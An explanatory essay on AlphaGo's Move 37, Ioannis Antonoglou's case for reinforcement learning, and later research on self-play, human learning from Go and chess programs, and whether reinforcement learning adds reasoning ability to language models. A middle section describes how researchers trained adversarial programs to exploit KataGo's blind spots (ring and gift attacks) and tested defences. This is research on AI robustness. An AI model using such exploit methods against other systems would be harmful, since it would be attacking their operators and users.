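# Ioannis Antonoglou on AlphaGo's Move 37 and whether machines can discover new knowledge

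## What was Move 37, and how did AlphaGo find it?

Move 37 was the nineteenth stone that AlphaGo placed in the second game of its match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo is a Go-playing program from DeepMind, Google's AI company. Professionals watching the game at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and people who work on AI now use "Move 37" to mean a machine finding something good that hardly any human would have tried.

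Ioannis Antonoglou, a founding engineer at DeepMind who is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Reflection AI, cites the move as a sign that AI can find what people had not thought of. He connects it to a wider claim about reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: a system does more of what earned reward and less of what did not. The alternative is imitation, where a system learns to predict what people did. A system that only imitates would seem limited to roughly the level of the people it copies, and the hope is that reinforcement learning lets it go further. AlphaGo used both methods, so it matters which of them produced the move.

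David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had Antonoglou write the low-level code that ran its neural networks fast on graphics chips (GPUs), as Kosner recounts in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*. Antonoglou then got the system working on Google's first tensor processing units (TPUs), custom neural-network chips that were still unreliable.

### The game in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who fills the last empty point next to an enemy group removes that group from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

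Much of opening strategy concerns how far from the edge to play, which players measure in lines counted inward from the side. Stones on the third line tend to secure territory along the edge, while stones on the fourth tend to build influence over the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. The target is usually on the third line, so the shoulder hit is usually on the fourth. The attacker lets the opponent have a thin strip along the edge and gets a wall of stones facing the centre in return.

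AlphaGo was playing Black. Lee had just placed a stone on the fourth line, on the right side of the board, and AlphaGo played a shoulder hit against it on the fifth line. By the standards of the time, this gave away too much territory, a strip four lines deep. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo five months before, says on Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

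Michael Redmond, a nine-dan professional (the top rank) who was commenting in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he assumed it belonged elsewhere. Others suspected a glitch, according to *It's not a human move*, a Quartz article from that week. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said, as quoted by Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*.

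Lee resigned after 211 moves. AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Lee's only win came in game four, after he played the surprising Move 78.

### Two networks and a search

A Go position offers around 250 legal moves and a game lasts around 150 moves, so there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences, too many for any computer to search. A program has to consider only some of the moves at each turn, and it has to stop looking ahead before the game ends and evaluate the position it has reached. AlphaGo had a neural network for each of these tasks. The policy network gave every possible move a probability, which AlphaGo used to choose which moves to consider. The value network estimated who would win from a given position.

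*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published about six weeks before the match, describes AlphaGo's design. Antonoglou is one of the paper's twenty authors.

The team first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server. On positions outside the training set, the network's most accurate version picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

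Then came reinforcement learning through self-play, which means that the system generates its training games by playing against itself. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward, z, was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing in between to mark a good or bad move along the way. Mathematically the switch from imitation to reinforcement learning is surprisingly small:

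Imitation: change in weights ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂(weights)

Self-play: change in weights ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂(weights)

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network assigns to move a in position s. In imitation, a is the human's move, and each update makes it more likely. In self-play, a is the network's own move, and the factor z makes it more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This is crude, because an update after a loss makes the good moves less likely along with the bad ones. The errors tend to average out over enough games, and the team ran 1.28 million games in a day on 50 GPUs. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games.

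The team trained the value network last, to predict the winner of a game from a single position. To produce the training data, the team had the improved policy network play some 30 million more games against itself and took one position from each. It used only one per game because, when it had tried training on whole human games, the network memorised the results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on games in the training set and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per self-play game, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou compares this network to the gut feeling that professionals describe when asked how they know a position is good.

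The networks needed a search to join them. On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues used, the policy network playing alone scored 1,517, and the full program on one machine scored 2,890. (A gap of 230 points means that the stronger side wins about 79% of the time.) AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible moves and replies by running many simulations. Each simulation goes like this:

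1. Start from the current position and follow the tree downwards, choosing a move at each step by the rule given below.
2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, score it twice: once with the value network, and once by playing the game out to the end with a much faster and weaker policy, also trained on human moves. Average the two scores.
3. Pass the result back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move along it.

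When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

### How an unlikely move gets a hearing

The rule in step 1 is to pick the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has rarely visited. It shrinks as the search visits the move and grows slowly as the search visits other moves instead.

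To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the favourite move has P = 0.3 and Q = 0.02, and gets 60% of the visits. A strange move has P = 0.0001, and its Q starts at 0 because the search has never tried it.

| Visits to the position | Score of the favourite | Score of the odd move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 + 5 × 0.3 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.27 | 5 × 0.0001 × 10 / 1 = 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 + 5 × 0.3 × 100 / 6,001 ≈ 0.045 | 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05 |

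After 100 visits, the odd move's total is too low for the search to try it. After 10,000, its total is higher than the favourite's, and the search tries it. (With these numbers, the totals cross a little before 9,000 visits.) If the first visit returns +0.1, the bonus halves to 0.025 and the total comes to 0.125, far above the favourite's, so the search keeps visiting the move as long as the evaluations stay high enough. If the first visit returns −0.1, the total drops to −0.075 and the search does not try the move again for a long time.

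A real position has dozens of other candidate moves besides these two, so the true threshold could be quite different. Still, 10,000 visits is not many for this program. Okun, reporting from a May 2017 Go and AI summit in Wuzhen, China, cites Silver as saying that the version that played Lee looked at 100,000 moves per second and searched about 50 moves deep.

The best-known number about Move 37 is a value of P. Just after the match, Google announced that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, and gave the same odds for Lee's Move 78. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, traces the figure to the policy trained to imitate human players. It is therefore an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play there, not of how good the move was, and it doesn't come from counting games. I would not rely on its precision, because a network that predicts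 the human move a little over half the time gives only rough estimates for events this rare.

### Which parts came from people

The policy network that suggested moves during the search and the fast policy that played positions out to the end were both trained on human games. The value network was trained on games that a network improved by reinforcement learning played against itself. That self-play network started as a copy of the one trained to imitate human moves, so human play shaped the value network too.

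DeepMind used the weaker, human-trained policy in the search even though it had a stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues tried both, and the human-trained one worked better. They guessed that this was because people play a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a network towards the single best one, which leaves the search less to explore. The value network, however, did better when it was built on the self-play policy than on the human-trained one.

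That comparison comes from the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. For the Lee match, DeepMind made both networks larger and trained them for longer. It also trained the value network on fast games that the whole program, including search, had played against itself, and repeated the process several times. None of these changes replaced the human-trained policy. Okun's report of Silver's talk in Wuzhen supports this, saying that the version that played Lee still had a policy network trained on skilled human games and that its successor switched to self-play data.

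Judging from AlphaGo's published design, the most likely explanation of Move 37 is that the network trained on human games gave the move a probability near zero, but the search explored it anyway and kept considering it because its evaluations were good enough. Those evaluations came partly from the value network, which was trained on self-play, and partly from fast playouts, whose moves were chosen by a policy trained on human games.

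### How good was it?

Professionals quickly came to appreciate the move. Redmond called it "creative" and "unique". An Younggil, an eight-dan professional, found it "rare and intriguing", but he also called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought the lead changed several times afterwards.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, would have made one other exchange first (a move and its reply) and then played the same move. This strongly supports AlphaGo's judgement, but it is weaker evidence that the move won the game. KataGo's main developer says that the program's assessment of the position hardly changes over Move 37 and the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good.

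In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. "Decisive" is too strong if AlphaGo's odds of winning barely changed when it played the move and Lee had good answers available, though the stone may well have proved useful later in the game.

According to the developer, a recent KataGo policy network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, far above the 1 in 10,000 figure. KataGo learned mainly from self-play, and its network ranks the move among the natural candidates in the position.

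## What does Antonoglou say the move shows?

Antonoglou says Move 37 showed that AlphaGo was creative and understood Go deeply. He said this in the podcast episode that Sequoia Capital published on 28 January 2025, after Stephanie Zhan, one of the hosts, asked what he was thinking when AlphaGo played the move. He said the team first thought AlphaGo had made an error. Then it "turned out to be a brilliant unconventional move", and he took it as a sign that AlphaGo "could think of things that people hadn't thought of before".

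Sequoia Capital is an investor in Reflection AI and lists Zhan as one of its two partners for the company. Its article about the investment, *Partnering with Reflection*, condenses Antonoglou's answer and omits the part about the suspected error. Kosner, who also retells the story of the move, is Sequoia's editorial director.

Silver similarly told MIT Technology Review that the move surprised "us, its makers", and that he considers it creative because it fell outside the way of playing that people had worked out over thousands of years. By that standard, there is a good case for calling the move creative, since it was very unusual for a human and a stronger program's later analysis supported it. "Deep understanding" is harder to establish from one move, because a program can find an excellent move by searching and still badly misjudge other positions, as AlphaGo did two games later.

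Antonoglou doesn't seem to use the example much. When the newsletter Turing Post interviewed him in early 2026, the interviewer brought up AlphaGo's success in 2016, and he talked about engineering and training methods without mentioning the move. His speaker biography for London Tech Week in June 2026 credits his systems with "computational creativity" but doesn't mention the move either. Across these interviews and articles, he discusses Move 37 once, because an interviewer asked. He returned to the general idea unprompted later in the Sequoia podcast, when he compared AlphaGo with today's language models and said that both "come up with solutions that we hadn't thought of".

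### From one move to a general argument

His wider case for reinforcement learning, in the same podcast, starts from a shortage of data. It has four steps:

1. Human data is finite. In January 2025 he expected text to last at least one more year, with other kinds of data adding perhaps another.
2. A system that learns by trial and error can generate its own experience, so it doesn't depend only on what people have already produced.
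3. Extra computation, such as search, turns a policy (a way of choosing actions) into a better policy. Training the system to imitate the better policy makes the gain permanent, and the process can then start again from a higher level.
4. So a developer who sets up the problem in the right way can "exchange compute for intelligence".

Researchers call the procedure in step 3 a policy improvement operator. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, shows how it works. The program searches from a position, and n(a) of its N visits go to move a. The network gives that move a probability p(a) and also makes an estimate, v, of the result. Once the game is over and the result z is known, training adjusts the network to reduce

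(z − v)² − Σ (n(a)/N) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe this combination of terms. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the shares of visits in the search.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives an odd move a probability of 0.0001, but the search evaluates it well and 60,000 of the 100,000 visits go to it. The training target for that move is then 0.6. The move adds about 5.5 to the error at its old probability and would add only about 0.3 at 0.6, so training raises the probability sharply. After enough games, the network gives moves of this kind a high probability immediately, which frees the next search to explore something else. This would explain why KataGo's network rates Move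 37 so highly before any search.

Move 37 is good evidence that search can improve on a policy, because AlphaGo's search chose a move that its human-trained policy network had given a very low probability. It is weaker evidence for the rest of step 3, because the policy network didn't learn from the searches, so AlphaGo didn't go through the full cycle of searching, imitating the result and searching again. The value network did learn from self-play, which gives some support to step 2. The move doesn't support step 1, because DeepMind wasn't short of human games.

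Step 4 is based on AlphaZero. Antonoglou says the team got a better player whenever it made the networks bigger or used more games.

The argument depends most on step 3, because improving the data is harder than generating it. Antonoglou acknowledges this, saying that when people simply trained language models on their own output, the models collapsed. In Go, the search can look ahead using the exact rules, and every game ends in a definite win or loss, so researchers can reliably tell whether the new policy is better. For language models, he suggests replacing the value network with a reward model (a second model that scores answers) or with the language model's own feedback. If the scores or feedback are wrong, though, the same cycle will train the model to repeat its mistakes.

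He is also more cautious about discovery than the Move 37 story might suggest. The podcast's other host, Sonya Huang, asked whether new scientific ideas would come from just making language models larger or would need reinforcement learning. He answered that models need reinforcement learning to get better at reasoning, because the internet contains too little text in which people explain their reasoning in detail. He didn't cite Move 37 as proof that language models would make discoveries.

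### ChatGPT as AlphaGo

Huang also asked when language models would have their "AlphaGo moment". Antonoglou said it had already happened, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He meant a public demonstration of how far AI had come, rather than a particular discovery. He said language models still lacked an AlphaZero moment, when "more compute directly translates to increased intelligence without human intervention". He expected that within five years, by January 2030.

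"Without human intervention" is a demanding condition. A year later, Antonoglou told Turing Post that his bet on reinforcement learning had been vindicated, since most leading models now used a lot of it. But he compared those models to AlphaGo, which had human help. It trained first on human data, which he likened to a language model's pre-training, and then used reinforcement learning, which he likened to post-training. Human testers also told the team what mistakes AlphaGo was making.

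He also said that reinforcement learning at the frontier needs to start from "an extremely powerful base model", meaning one already trained on a large body of mostly human text and code. Reflection decided to build one because it thought the West had no open model good enough. AlphaZero started from random weights and needed no such model. By his description, language models in early 2026 were therefore still closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero.

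His definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't require anything like Move 37 either. He told Turing Post that AGI is an agent that can do what a human can do with software on a computer. He thinks building one will take better engineering and better combinations of existing methods, but no fundamental scientific breakthrough.

### Move 78 and the blind spot

Antonoglou first cautions that games are only a limited guide to the real world, which he calls "messy" and "unbounded". AlphaZero was given the exact rules of its games, so it could simulate the effect of any move perfectly. Most real problems have no such simulator. He and his colleagues later built MuZero, which learns its own simulator, and he presents it as a step towards real problems rather than a complete solution.

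His second qualification comes from game four, the game AlphaGo lost. AlphaGo didn't expect Lee's Move 78. According to Antonoglou, it judged the move to be a mistake and kept evaluating itself as ahead, so it didn't respond properly. He calls this a blind spot, and he also refers to this kind of failure as "hallucination", the usual word for a language model's confident falsehoods.

After the match, the team built a benchmark of AlphaGo's mistakes and tried several ways to fix them. The most effective was to improve and scale up what they were already doing. They trained a bigger, deeper network on more data, then moved to AlphaZero. After that, Antonoglou says, "we didn't have any hallucinations anymore". He also says AlphaZero solved AlphaGo's problems with blind spots and robustness.

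There is a theoretical reason to hope for this. If a system has a weakness, a copy playing against it should learn to exploit the weakness, and the system should then learn to defend against the attack. Researchers have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Self-play in practice has no such guarantee, and a copy with the same blind spot may never attack it.

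### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, which trains in the AlphaZero style and is far stronger than any human. They trained an attacking program to beat one fixed version of KataGo rather than to play well in general. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As the attacker improved, the team moved it from early, weak versions of KataGo to stronger ones, and then to ones with more search.

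The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers patched that weakness and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

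This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers judge much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it.

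Other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should win almost none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also exploited the weakness without computer help. After studying the attacker's games, he won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

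KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Three attempts at a defence

Several of the same researchers then tested whether a more determined defence would work. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three:

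- **Practice positions.** They tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained for much longer on positions from known attacks.
- **An arms race.** They trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's main developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer instead, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

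New attackers beat all three. The table gives some of their win rates, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same experiments.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
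| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, newly trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race, newly trained attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids that move.

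The defences helped. After the arms race, the newly trained attacker did well at 512 visits but almost always lost at 4,096, and attacks generally took more computation than they had against the undefended KataGo. But each defence worked mainly against the attacks it was trained on. Small changes to the shape of the ring, which make little difference to a human defender, caused the same mistake again.

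These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that scale and self-play remove blind spots. KataGo had both, yet its blind spot was so basic that a human beginner can learn to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network as the cause and think self-play, which Antonoglou credits with removing AlphaGo's blind spots, is a likely one. A system that only plays an opponent with the same strength and the same way of choosing moves may rarely explore unusual positions, and so may keep a blind spot.

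Neither team attacked the original AlphaZero, but Timbers and colleagues, mostly DeepMind researchers, came closest. They trained their own version of AlphaZero and then trained a second program to exploit it. According to Wang and colleagues, the exploiter won 90% of its Go games when the AlphaZero version played without search and 65% when that version used 800 visits per move. The original AlphaZero probably had similar weaknesses, since it learned in much the same way, but these experiments don't prove it.

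Antonoglou may have meant only that AlphaZero no longer made the mistakes on DeepMind's benchmark, and that strong opponents playing normal Go could no longer provoke them. The attacks on KataGo don't contradict that. Later in the same podcast, he says that systems like these can be "susceptible to adversarial attacks".

More recent work points the same way, though less directly. *When Actions Disappear*, from May 2026, covers much smaller games, including simplified forms of poker. An adversary removes the most important options from an agent trained by self-play. Longer training didn't help the agents recover. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over removing options at random grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. This attack isn't possible in Go, where an opponent can't delete legal moves, but it is another case where more of the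 same training didn't remove a weakness.

### Who finds the blind spots?

In the podcast, Antonoglou said the only way to find out where AlphaGo would fail was to have the best humans play against it. Lee did find a blind spot that way. But KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, and apparently no one exploited its ring weakness until Wang and colleagues found it with a program that loses to amateurs.

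By 2026 his view was broader. He told Turing Post that sharing models makes them safer, because other people can build on them, test them and "find the blind spots". He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open AI agent whose behaviour had recently caused alarm. He called it "a good thing" because people outside the big labs learned from it that an agent with access to a computer can do things that even an expert doesn't expect. Reflection's business is built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so he also has a commercial reason to hold this view.

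KataGo's history supports his view that openness helps people find weaknesses. Its developers had published versions from throughout its training, and Wang and colleagues used them to strengthen their attacker step by step. Other Go players then reproduced the attack and reported new forms of it. But openness also helps attackers. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open system and use it against a closed one. People have already used the ring attack to beat FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

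Fixing a weakness after outsiders find it has proved harder. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo.

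## Has reinforcement learning gone beyond human knowledge since?

People use Move 37 to support three claims: that a machine can play better than people, that it can find something people didn't know, and that people can then learn it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a calculator beats people at arithmetic without discovering anything, and a machine could discover something that nobody understands.

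### Go without human games

AlphaGo learned partly from human games, so its win over Lee didn't show how far a machine could get without them. DeepMind tested this with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and knew only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in October 2017 by Silver, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, describes the program.

AlphaGo Zero used the full cycle of search and imitation that AlphaGo had lacked. After 36 hours of training, it surpassed the version that beat Lee, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. It ran on 4 TPUs, while the older version ran on 48.

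The 100–0 score overstates what DeepMind gained by dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, a more modern network design added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more.

Two other comparisons are fairer. The team trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The team also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and played it against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and design plus human data and some hand-built features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it. In Go, at least, a program doesn't need human examples and may well play better without them.

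AlphaGo Zero rediscovered a lot of what people knew, including influence, territory and how to keep groups of stones alive. It also found five common *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out. One of these, the 3-3 invasion, was its most frequent corner sequence 47 hours into training. It later preferred a variation that was new to professionals. Beginners learn early about ladders, a type of capture that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

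This is better evidence of discovery than Move 37 because the program had no human moves to copy, and it preferred the new variation across many games rather than in one position.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero. Hassabis writes that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, beat the best specialised programs of the time and still came up with interesting new strategies. Chess programs had been stronger than people for years, so the new strategies are more surprising than the program's strength.

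### Can people learn what the machine found?

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and worked in four steps:

1. Look for a direction that separates the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred from lines it rejected.
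2. Keep the concept only if a second AI system, which doesn't know it, can learn it from examples.
3. Keep it only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstruct it better than patterns from human games do.
4. Find positions that express the concept strongly, and turn them into puzzles.

Four grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then solved a new set on the same concepts.

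| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so giving up the queen several moves later was worthwhile for White. The grandmaster who saw this concept missed all four puzzles on it at first, then solved two of the four new ones.

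All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player got only one more puzzle right. There was no comparison group, so the scores may have risen because the second set was easier. "Correct" also meant choosing AlphaZero's move. In their 2025 version, Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and add that all four players were current or former world champions. The study is decent evidence that the very best players can learn some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge.

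Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger sample in Go for *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysing more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They found that players made better decisions and played new moves more often after superhuman programs arrived. An AI program judged the quality of the moves, so some of the improvement could be players learning to agree with AI. But the programs beat all human players, so agreeing with them more is probably a real improvement.

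The American Go teacher Nate Morse described the change in an August 2026 interview with Lantz, who writes the newsletter Donkeyspace. He thinks the main lesson was that players can break off almost any standard sequence early if the rest of the board justifies it, and that this mattered more than any new sequences to copy. He also thinks that top professionals no longer apply most of what they learn from AI when they play each other, and that weaker players are too quick to accept its suggestions as the correct answers.

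Antonoglou is optimistic about this kind of learning. He told Hurley in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* that machines that are better than us at particular tasks help us improve at other things we care about, because we can learn from them or use them to build better tools.

### The best human against KataGo

Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones before KataGo's first move. Morse puts that advantage at about 18 points. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5.

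The terms favoured Shin in other ways. According to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), he had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't think during his turns. Morse believes the organisers also turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

Even so, he was impressed. He says professionals lose about 90% of their casual games against FineArt at the same handicap, and he doubts anyone has beaten it by as much as 11.5 points. Machines are clearly still ahead, since nobody seriously proposed an even game, but three games are too few to measure the gap precisely.

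In the second game, Shin also used what he had learned from a machine. He chose a long, complicated corner sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. The Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* (2026) reported that he protected his lead in the third game by avoiding fights.

### Does it give language models new abilities?

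Language models start from human text, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Usually, the model attempts problems in mathematics or code, and a verifier (an automatic check of whether the answer is right) provides the reward. Models get much better at such problems, but it is unclear whether they are learning to solve new ones or just becoming more reliable at those they could already solve occasionally. Researchers call the latter "sharpening".

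Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, separated the two by giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt will almost always fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. If training adds abilities, the trained model should still outperform its base model when both get many attempts.

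Reinforcement learning usually didn't expand the range of problems the models could solve. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The same happened with code and with mathematics involving images. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell.

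Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve, so the test can detect new abilities.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training struggles here. A popular method has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt the score

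(reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

with a tiny constant added to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. Self-play in Go avoids this, because one side wins every game however badly both of them play.

Several papers have replied to Yue and colleagues. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that longer, carefully controlled training can teach models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that what models lose in training hides what they gain. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't improve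 this result, but it makes the model repeat its most common solutions and lose rarer ones that it might need for other problems.

They found that during ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, it outperformed its base model on difficult tests where each had 256 attempts per problem. With no successes to reward, this training could only make failed answers less likely, but that was apparently enough to improve the model.

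Cai and colleagues got a bigger gain by adding teaching. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of the model's ability, trained it on worked solutions from a teacher, and went back to reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the limit can move, but not that reinforcement learning alone can move it.

The table shows their results alongside those of Chen and colleagues and two works from November 2026, *What Broke & Why* and Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*.

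| Work | Training | Success on one attempt | Success in many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary, from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data | 37.3% → 37.7% | 75.2% → 70.6% (256 attempts) |
| *What Broke & Why* | Ordinary | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (64 attempts) |
| Bangera and Gupta | Ordinary | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (256 attempts) |
| Cai and colleagues | Ordinary | not averaged here | down 0.5 points (256 attempts) |
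| Cai and colleagues | With a teacher | up for all five models | up 9.8 points (256 attempts) |

Bangera and Gupta also favor sharpening as the explanation, because their model could already solve nearly all the problems before training, although it solved slightly more afterward. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after ordinary training, a model solved 5.4% of problems that the base model couldn't, but failed on 6.3% that the base model could solve. Sharpening therefore seems to be the main effect of ordinary training in these experiments. Training also adds some new abilities, but the losses roughly cancel them out. However, the models are small by current standards, and the tests mostly use short problems with known answers. Longer training on harder tasks could produce different results.

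The two effects are also harder to tell apart than they sound, because sharpening individual steps can make a practically unsolvable problem solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements multiply over a long chain of reasoning. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the whole chain about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time.

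Move 37 is hard to classify by this test because the result depends on the number of samples. Taking the 1 in 10,000 figure at face value, 256 samples from AlphaGo's human-trained policy would include the move only about 2.5% of the time, so it would look like a new ability. With 10,000 samples, the chance rises to 63%, and it would look like an ability the policy already had. AlphaGo added to this policy a way to recognise that the move was good.

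### New results in mathematics

Hassabis calls DeepMind's AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, since it combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the organisers already had solutions to every problem, and solving problems with known answers can't show that a machine has discovered something new.

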